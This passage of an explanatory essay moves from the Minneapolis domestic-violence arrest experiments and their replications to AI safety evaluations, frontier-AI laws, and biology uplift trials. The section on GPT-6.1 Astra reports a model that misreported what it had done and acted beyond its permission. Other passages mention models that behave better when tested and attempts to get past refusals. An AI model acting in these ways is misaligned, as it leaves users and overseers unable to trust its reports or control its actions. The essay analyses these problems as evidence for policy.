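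Sherman and Cohn also argued that publicity made replication possible. The number of departments in their survey willing to repeat the experiment rose from 12 in 1984 to 26 in 1985. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the federal agency that had funded the first trial, committed money to replications only after the second wave of news coverage. But publicity also created obstacles, because the new mandatory arrest laws prevented researchers in some states from assigning suspects at random. In Milwaukee, a feminist organization opposed a replication because it believed that Minneapolis had already proved that arrest worked, and that it would therefore be unethical to withhold arrest from some victims.

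### Five more trials

NIJ funded six replications, providing about $750,000 for each. NRCDV (2001), a resource centre on domestic violence, lists all six, but researchers never completed the one in Atlanta. Every trial compared arrest with less formal responses and used both police records and victim interviews. The local teams otherwise chose their own designs.

| Site | Features of the design |
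|---|---|
| Omaha, Nebraska | Interviewed victims after 6 and 12 months; ran a separate trial for suspects who had left before the police arrived |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | Compared arrest with a citation to appear in court and with advice or separation; left out victims who asked for an arrest |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Compared a short arrest, a longer arrest and a warning, in 1,200 cases |
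| Dade County, Florida | Assigned half the cases to arrest; also tested follow-up contact with victims |
| Colorado Springs, Colorado | Compared four responses, so only about a quarter of the suspects were in the arrest group |

The new trials fixed the main weakness of the report pads. Officers learned which response to use only after telling the researchers that a case qualified. In Milwaukee, officers reported each case by telephone, and a researcher then opened a sealed envelope. Officers there followed the assignment in 98 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent in Minneapolis.

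The published results conflicted. In Omaha, Charlotte and Milwaukee, suspects assigned to arrest reoffended more than the others, while in Dade County and Colorado Springs they reoffended somewhat less. The result could also depend on how long researchers followed the suspects. In Milwaukee, arrest seemed to reduce violence at first but increase it in the long run.

Researchers in Milwaukee and Dade County offered an explanation after finding that arrest reduced repeat violence among suspects with jobs but roughly doubled it among those without. The fear of losing his job if he went to jail again might deter a man, but arrest might only anger someone who had no job to lose. If this was right, mandatory arrest protected some women but put others, many of them in poor neighbourhoods, at greater risk.

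The evidence for this was suggestive but not conclusive. Another analysis, of four of the experiments, found only that arrest did no good among unemployed suspects. In Minneapolis, where about 60 percent of suspects were unemployed, Sherman and Berk had found that arrest worked best whether or not the suspect had a job, though their sample was too small to test this well. Employment was also not randomly assigned, so unemployed suspects may have differed from the rest in age, criminal record or neighbourhood, and any of these could explain why arrest affected them differently.

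### The pooled analysis of 2001

Much of the conflict came from differences in how the teams chose cases and measured violence. Maxwell and colleagues therefore combined the original data from all five replications. They kept only cases in which a man had attacked a female partner, counted each suspect once, and used the same measures everywhere. This left 4,032 cases, which they analysed according to the response the lottery had assigned.

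Based on victim interviews, about 36 percent of suspects in the arrest group reoffended, compared with 48 percent in the other group. This reduction of a quarter was statistically significant and did not differ significantly between sites. Victims in the arrest group also reported about 30 percent fewer incidents. In the police records, the share of suspects who reoffended within six months was only about 4 percent lower with arrest, and two other measures were 8 and 10 percent lower. None of these three reductions was significant.

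The police records can still rule out an effect as large as the one in Minneapolis. If a fifth of the suspects who weren't arrested reappeared in the records, a 4 percent reduction would be less than one percentage point, while the halving suggested by the first trial would be ten points. With about 1,700 suspects in the arrest group and 2,300 in the other, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. The interviews leave more room for a substantial effect, but only about 70 percent of victims gave one during the initial follow-up period, and those who didn't may have had different experiences.

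Arrest therefore probably helps a little on average, but less than the first trial suggested. Maxwell and colleagues found no period in which arrested men were more likely to reoffend than the other suspects, which counts against the long-term increase reported in Milwaukee. Arrest could still harm some victims even if it helps on average. Most suspects did not reoffend even without an arrest, while about 8 percent of the interviewed victims reported more than 82 percent of the new incidents. The researchers warned that arresting everyone might divert police from the most dangerous men.

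### Deaths in Milwaukee

In 2012 and 2013, Sherman and a colleague searched death records for all 1,125 victims in the Milwaukee experiment. Over 23 years, 93 of every 1,000 victims whose partners had been arrested died, compared with 57 of every 1,000 whose partners had been warned. The death rate was 64 percent higher in the arrest group, with a confidence interval of 2 to 163 percent. The increase was 98 percent among Black victims and 9 percent among white victims.

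Most of the 91 deaths among the victims were from heart disease and other illnesses. Only three were murders, and the murder rate was the same in both groups, so violence does not explain the difference. The researchers suggested that seeing a partner arrested might cause lasting stress that damages health, but they had no measurements of stress to test this.

The result is alarming but fragile. Only about 21 of the deaths were in the warning group, so a few more would have made the difference statistically insignificant. The two groups also differed on three of the eight characteristics the researchers checked, including whether the suspect had a job, although adjusting for these made the estimated effect larger. The gap between Black and white victims is even less certain, because chance alone would produce one that large about one time in four. The researchers had not predicted any of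 this, and they recommended checking death records from Charlotte, Omaha and Dade County. Even so, they argued that the finding might justify repealing mandatory arrest laws, noting that Wisconsin had based its law on a six-month study from another state.

### Why the laws stayed

The conflicting replications did little to reverse the move towards arrest. In Social Science Space's *Stories of Research to Reality* (2015), Claire Renzetti, who studies violence against women, says that arrest became best practice around the time of the 1994 Violence Against Women Act. She credits both the Minneapolis experiment and the replications, even though three of the five had at first seemed to contradict it. According to an undated article in Police Magazine, 90 percent or more of police agencies at least encourage arrest. In an essay for AAPSS, an academy of social scientists, Sherman calls the move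 towards arrest the policy change he regrets most, and complains that legislatures use the findings they like and ignore the rest.

That complaint is only partly fair. Legislators could draw no clear guidance from the replications, and the pooled analysis modestly supported arrest. Many supporters also believed that a man who beats his partner deserves arrest whether or not it deters him. As Lempert noted, people who hold that view can consistently regard the experiments as irrelevant. Police departments also still had to worry about lawsuits.

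Sherman and Cohn had defended early publicity partly by arguing that a crime policy is easier to change than a dam is to tear down. This was true of a police chief's instructions but much less true of a state law. Once a law had passed, evidence that might have persuaded legislators to leave arrest decisions to officers had to persuade them to repeal the law.

The income experiments were not replicated, for nearly the opposite reason. The policy they tested had lost its support, so there was little point in paying for another trial. Cost also mattered, since NIJ's grants for the five completed arrest trials totaled less than $4 million, about a twentieth of the cost of Seattle-Denver.

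At that price, NIJ could have planned trials in several cities from the start, as Lempert would have preferred. The first newspaper story appeared in 1983, the replications' results came out in the early 1990s, and the pooled analysis followed in 2001. If legislators had seen mixed results in 1984, they might still have passed the same laws, but they would have had the evidence before deciding.

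## How AI safety evaluations come to decide releases and rules

Police chiefs and legislators who heard about the Minneapolis result were free to decide whether to act on it. AI developers, by contrast, often say before testing a model what they will do if it crosses a certain threshold, and some laws now require them to keep such promises. An AI safety evaluation can therefore change a decision faster than a social experiment could, and with less public argument about whether the result was right.

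### Four kinds of evaluation

In a capability test, testers give a model a set of tasks, such as virology questions or practice computers to break into, and score its answers. If a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, or 60 percent, and the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the model could be above or below a threshold of 65 percent. The score is also a minimum, because someone who gives the model better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts may get better results than the testers did.

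Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might assign a programming job that the model can't finish and check whether it reports the failure. The result is a rate, such as false reports in 2 percent of jobs, and it depends heavily on the situations the testers choose. Tests can't easily rule out rare behaviour. If a model does nothing wrong in 300 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 incidents in a million uses. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

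An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model. When researchers randomly assign who gets the model, the trial has the same design as the income experiments, and the result is the difference in performance between the two groups. Researchers have run such trials to test whether AI helps novices with biology. Recruiting people and watching them work takes time, so a developer may have a newer model before the results are in.

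Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through. In a safeguard test, specialists try to get past these defences. They can count successful attempts, or the hours until the first one, but the conclusion is usually a judgement about whether a real attacker would succeed. If a team fails after 100 hours, the safeguards may be strong, or the team may have overlooked a method that someone else will find.

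A release decision usually depends on several of these results together. A model with a high virology score may be acceptable if its safeguards hold, while a weaker model may not need safeguards. So if a capability test understates what a model can do, the developer may see no need to test its safeguards properly.

### Thresholds that companies set

Most leading developers publish a framework that sets capability thresholds and describes what they will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier would count as "High", and OpenAI would release it only with adequate safeguards. A model that could open up entirely new routes would count as "Critical", and OpenAI would need safeguards even while developing it. A group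 of employees reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership decides.

The developer therefore chooses the tests, interprets the results and can change the rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Still, employees and outsiders can hold a company to a threshold it has published.

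The framework also has to specify what happens when a result is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter protections against weapons misuse because the company could not rule out that the model needed them. If the rule had required proof of danger, the same results would have led to a release without those protections.

In September 2026 several companies made further promises at the White House, in a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part, and the administration was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. An audit might reveal that a company had ignored its own test results, but so far the accord sets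 no legal penalty for doing so.

### What laws and government testers add

The table compares the main routes from a result to a decision as of early December 2026.

| Route | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results | What a bad result requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The developer, and the public if the developer publishes them | Whatever the developer has promised, usually safeguards or a delay |
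| EU AI Act | The developer; the EU's AI Office can also run its own | The AI Office, with limited publication | The developer must reduce the risk; the European Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public sees a summary; a state office gets summaries on internal use | The developer must follow its own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The public sees a summary; a state office oversees developers | Much the same as in California |
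| British and American government institutes | Government staff | The institute and the developer, sometimes the public | Nothing |

The EU AI Act gives officials the most power. It presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU, if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

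A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it define their own risk levels, send the AI Office a report on each new model, and promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code also calls for outside evaluators in most cases, but even in Europe the developer normally makes the first judgement about its own results. The Commission can still demand access to a model, have it tested again, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

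California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, they send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Although the framework is public, a developer that commits to little in it has less to comply with.

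New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 drops this ban and largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither state's law lets officials block a model for doing badly in a test.

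Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release under voluntary agreements. The American centre has also tested Chinese models. These institutes have no sales to protect, and their staff, unlike a company's, may have access to classified knowledge about weapons. But they depend on developers for early access, and a developer can release a model regardless of what the institutes find.

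### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI gave more weight to the behaviour tests than to the capability tests.

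Jain's explanation gives the direction of the change but no rates for either model. Without rates and the number of tests, an outsider can't tell how strong the evidence was. Suppose the old model gave a false report in 20 of 1,000 jobs and the new one in 30 of 1,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. With 10,000 jobs for each model, the same rates would almost certainly reflect a real difference. Even that difference might arise because a more capable model gets further through a long task and takes more actions, which gives it more to misreport.

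The description also shifted slightly as it spread. In Zeff's account, the model showed "higher" levels of deception than its predecessor. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports what the company viewed as "high" levels. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would count as "higher" but probably not as "high". The number of news reports adds little confirmation, because the underlying evidence in all of them was OpenAI's own testing. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the story to the *Wall Street Journal*, where Zeff's article appeared, and IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) credits "multiple reports".

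Outsiders could not check the result because they would need access to a model OpenAI had decided not to release. The disclosure laws would have helped very little. California requires a public risk summary when a developer releases a model, so a cancelled model needs none. The state also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape control as a reportable incident, but not when the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. As a result, the public learns more about models that passed their tests than about models that failed.

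There is still reason to believe OpenAI. It gave up a launch it had expected within weeks and would have had little reason to invent a problem, although a reputation for caution is also valuable. It is much harder to know whether cancelling was the right decision. The April 2025 framework had no threshold for honesty with users, so under that version the decision would have been a matter of judgement. Since no customers used the model, nobody will find out how much harm it would have done.

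Cancelling the launch also left some risk, because a developer can use a model internally without releasing it. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, according to Ray. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. A test used only to decide whether to release a model comes too late to prevent harm from its use inside the company.

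### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to intervene earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation for the most capable models with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

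Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. The government could then stop a company's work over a bad test result, rather than only requiring the company to disclose it. Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply.

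Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps in this direction. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new leading model for research on improving later ones. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei, the company's CEO, wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

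David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He argued that a big developer with a single family of models can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, but firms making many small custom models cannot. The arithmetic supports this, since a $2 million assessment would add 0.02 percent to the expenses of a developer that spends $10 billion on a model and 200 percent to those of a firm that spends $1 million. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the essay appeared, also has an obvious interest in the outcome.

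How much this matters depends on which models the law would cover. SB 53's revenue limit exempts small firms from its main duties, and Congress could do the same. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and alter. A law that fully answers Sacks's objection would leave those models untested.

Amodei's plan also assumes that careful developers can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If dangerous behaviour can escape careful testing, mandatory tests could reassure people more than they protect them.

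Congress had passed none of this into law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects them to be more willing to act, though the White House may resist. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

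### How a blocking law raises the cost of error

A test can fail by clearing a dangerous model or by flagging a safe one. Suppose 10 of 200 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and clear one dangerous model. If a flag only leads the developer to look again, the 19 false alarms take some staff time. If the law blocks flagged models, about two-thirds of the blocked models will be safe.

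Each of those mistakes could cause serious harm. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The proposed wait is 9 to 13 weeks, and a block could last longer. In the meantime, customers would be unable to use a safe model, and opponents of the law would have a good example to cite.

Wrongly clearing a model could also do more harm. If the government requires a test and a model passes, customers and other regulators may treat the pass as official approval and check less themselves. Developers now use different tests, so one company may notice a danger that another misses. If they all had to use the same test, a single flaw in it could let through dangerous models from every developer. Developers would also have more reason to train models to pass that test. And a legislature may be slow to change a rule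 after the evidence changes, as happened with the mandatory arrest laws.

A regulator could try to balance the two costs. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, given its test results. Let M be the cost of letting a dangerous model through, and F the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking is the cheaper choice on average when:

q × M > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should block any model with more than about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. Most models near that line would be safe, so a sensible policy would produce many decisions that looked wrong afterwards. Officials would also have to tell a 1 percent chance from a 4 percent one, and current tests are probably not that precise.

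The usual legal definitions of danger make it harder to base decisions on test results. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, a confidential Anthropic draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. No test measures deaths, so to get from a virology score to an expected number of casualties, officials would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, and whether the safeguards would stop them.

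To block training, officials would have to judge a model before it was finished. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability. Officials would have to predict whether a model would exceed that level from its planned computing power, the results of earlier models or tests during training. If they blocked a model because of a mistaken forecast, they would have no finished model to test and so no direct way to discover the mistake.

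## Trials of whether AI helps novices with biology

The biological thresholds that AI developers set mostly address the fear that a model could help someone with little training do work that now takes a specialist. Uplift trials test this by comparing people who can use the model with people who have only the internet. Their samples are far smaller than those of the income experiments. The best-known laboratory trial enrolled 153 people, while the Seattle-Denver experiment had about 4,800 families.

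Such trials are also rare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running one. OpenAI had published a trial in January 2024, but that trial used a model the company had since replaced, which may be why the institute did not count it.

### OpenAI's study and the correction for multiple comparisons

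OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone had up to five hours to answer five questions about stages of making a biological weapon. Specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

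Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. These gains are hard to compare because the experts had a version of GPT-4 that never refused a dangerous question, while the students had the public version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals.

OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It had compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, in five tasks, for two kinds of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect at all, a 5 percent limit would still produce 2.5 significant results on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

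1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92, or 92 percent

OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which reduces these false alarms by dividing the limit by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, the limit falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, so a difference counts only if chance would produce one that large less than once in a thousand trials.

Critics argued that the correction had hidden a real effect. People worried about weapons mainly want to know whether the answers were more accurate overall, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test. The correction also makes real effects much easier to miss. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement, so at a 5 percent limit the observed difference has to exceed 1.64 standard errors. If the true effect is twice its standard error, the study would detect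 it about 64 percent of the time. At a 0.1 percent limit, the difference has to exceed 3.09 standard errors, and the study would detect the same effect only about 14 percent of the time.

OpenAI itself made a similar point, writing that standard statistical methods guard against false alarms, but that in a test for danger, a missed effect may be far worse than a false alarm.

This is a good criticism of the correction, but it does not show that the effect was real. Anyone who measures 50 things and then decides which one matters most can usually find something significant. OpenAI's account does not mention choosing total accuracy as the main outcome in advance. If OpenAI had done so, it would have needed to correct only for testing experts and students separately, using a significance threshold of 2.5 percent for each.

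A regulator in 2024 could have concluded that GPT-4 without refusals might help experts find and write down dangerous information, but that the size of the help was unknown. A forum post headed *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on bioterrorism claimed much more than that. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) OpenAI's own summary, "at most a mild uplift", sets an upper limit that a non-significant test cannot establish. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought this summary might be an overstatement. Walsh made the same complaint about a RAND Corporation study's conclusion that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, because the study had tested only whether they helped people write plans.

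Nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous either. OpenAI tried counting the answers that scored at least 8 out of 10. Participants with GPT-4 gave more of these on almost every question, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

### A result too close to the line

Anthropic did say what size of effect would matter. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model in May 2025, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

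| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the 2.8 threshold, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic still judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards.

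The data support that judgement. What the ± figures measure is unclear from the description of the trial, but the 95 percent interval for the Opus 4 ratio includes 2.8 on all three readings below. If the figures are standard deviations, meaning the spread of individual scores, and each group had nine people, the interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If they are 95 percent margins of error for the averages, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. If they are standard errors, it is wider still.

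A ratio also depends heavily on the control group. If the people with only the internet had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.86 and Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold, even though nobody using it had done any better. In a group of nine, one person scoring 27 points lower would reduce the average by those three points.

The control group scored too high for any group to reach the upper line, which marked the result that Anthropic had defined as clearly dangerous. Five times the control group's 25 percent is 125 percent, which is impossible if scores stop at 100. Anthropic also gave the line as a gain of 80 percentage points, which would have required a score of 105.

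It mattered, then, that Anthropic's rule did not require such a result before the company added safeguards. The new safeguards included more than 100 security measures against theft of the model and filters that blocked answers about weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted practice with these protections before they became essential, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The company described the step as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

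The evidence also included the judgment of Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days and thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic released the weaker Sonnet 4 without the extra protections, although the trial had used an earlier, probably less capable version of that model.

A regulator could conclude with some confidence from this trial that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, because a gap of 38 points is hard to attribute to chance, even with groups this small. But the trial did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, or that anyone could have carried out one of the plans.

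### From the page to the laboratory

By 2025, AI models were doing too well on written biology tests for the results to be reassuring. OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. But a person who can get a correct answer from a chatbot may still make mistakes in the lab that ruin the experiment.

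*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt to test in a real laboratory whether AI helps novices with biology. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial with partners between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that used low-risk materials but required many of the skills needed to build a virus. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet.

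The procedures were much stricter than those of the 1970s. Active Site pre-registered its main outcome, and an independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the two groups. The groups were similar at the start, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main analysis included everyone who enrolled, even those who dropped out. The team did change some details. After the trial, it cut the amount of virus required to pass one task to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it. It made this change before anyone knew how the groups had performed.

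The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, partly funded the study and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, which is a reason for some caution. However, funders had no authority over the design, and the pre-registration and public code make it hard to bias the result unnoticed.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
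|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5% | 7% |
| Core task: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Extra task: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

### What four successes against five can show

The percentages in the first row represent four people who succeeded with AI and five who succeeded without it. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Access to AI could therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

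The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But only five people in the control group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed about 13 successes, more than twice as many, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

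AI users did better at growing cells, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who completed the programme, 80 percent of AI users and 63 percent of the others succeeded, a difference that is significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.025). Leaving out dropouts can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, as it may have in New Jersey. Here it probably did little harm, because the two groups lost almost the same number of people, 13 and 12.

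The bigger doubt is about multiple comparisons. Active Site tested four tasks separately as secondary outcomes and made no correction, reasoning that each measured a different skill. Under the Bonferroni rule that OpenAI had used, the significance threshold would have been 1.25 percent, and the cell result would have failed either way. In both studies, whether a possible effect counted as significant depended on the decision about correction. A regulator who reads only whether a result was "significant" would not see that decision.

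After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers added a Bayesian analysis. This method starts with a broad assumption about how large an effect might be, then uses the data to calculate how probable each size is. They also assumed that AI's effects on the different tasks were related, so the many successes in growing cells could inform the estimates for tasks in which hardly anyone succeeded. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86 percent.

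That is a more useful answer than "not significant", though it depends on the tasks being alike enough to pool, and the researchers chose the analysis after the trial. They also report that AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 steps in the tasks, but that count overstates the evidence because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a small early lead is counted again at later steps.

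The trial is therefore fairly good evidence for a regulator that the models of mid-2025 did not triple novices' success at ordinary laboratory tasks, but it does not settle whether they had no effect or raised success by half. For the core sequence, the statistical model's best estimate was a ratio of 1.32, which would raise the success rate from about 7 to 9 percent. The trial cannot show whether an increase of that size would be dangerous. Participants also did not have to find materials or equip a laboratory, and the trial did not test experts or teams.

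### How the result was retold

The result surprised most of the specialists who had predicted it. On average, the specialists had expected 12 percent of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. A co-author, writing for METR, says that several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk also moved much closer together once respondents had seen the result and one another's forecasts. Some of that agreement may have come from seeing the other forecasts. The trial was a reason to lower the highest estimates, but it was too small to support much confidence in any particular number.

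Other descriptions varied with which outcome the writer put first. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* led with a secondary outcome, and its headline omitted that 55 percent succeeded at the same task without AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was more careful. It gave the main result, reported "a positive trend", and later explained that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. It also put AI users ahead at 16 of 17 steps, while the paper reports 21 of 22, presumably because the two divide the tasks differently.

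A second trial published in 2026 led to much bolder claims. It gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scale Labs, a partner in the study, told the public that years of study could in some cases "be approximated in hours with an LLM". The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives the scores as about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, so AI users still got most of the problems wrong. The ratio of those scores is only 3.4, so the 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model or compares odds instead of percentages.

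### Why people did better on paper

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The trials used models mostly of the same generation, so better AI is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Some of the laboratory data fit this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. Over the eight weeks, AI users also became less convinced that the models were helping them. If manual skill is the main obstacle, written trials like Anthropic's overstate the danger, and better chatbots may not change that quickly.

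A reanalysis suggests that bad advice was also to blame. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Part of that task was a puzzle people could solve entirely on a computer. The original records suggested that 56 of the 77 had solved it and that only 12 of those, or 21 percent, had then succeeded at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several possible materials and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, so the manual work was perhaps only half the obstacle it had seemed.

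The 41 percent is probably an overestimate, since people who solved the puzzle may also have been better in the laboratory. It also describes only the AI group, so it does not measure uplift. People without AI did about as well at this task overall, which suggests that the models' mistakes may have cancelled out their help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and other SecureBio scientists similarly warn against treating laboratory inexperience as a security strategy.

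The distinction matters for policy because novices' lack of manual skill would also protect against next year's models, at least for a while, whereas a model's wrong advice protects only until a developer fixes it.

### Trials that describe last year's models

Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Participants received two of them partway through, one just four days before the end, so the treatment changed during the experiment. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, whereas a developer usually has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

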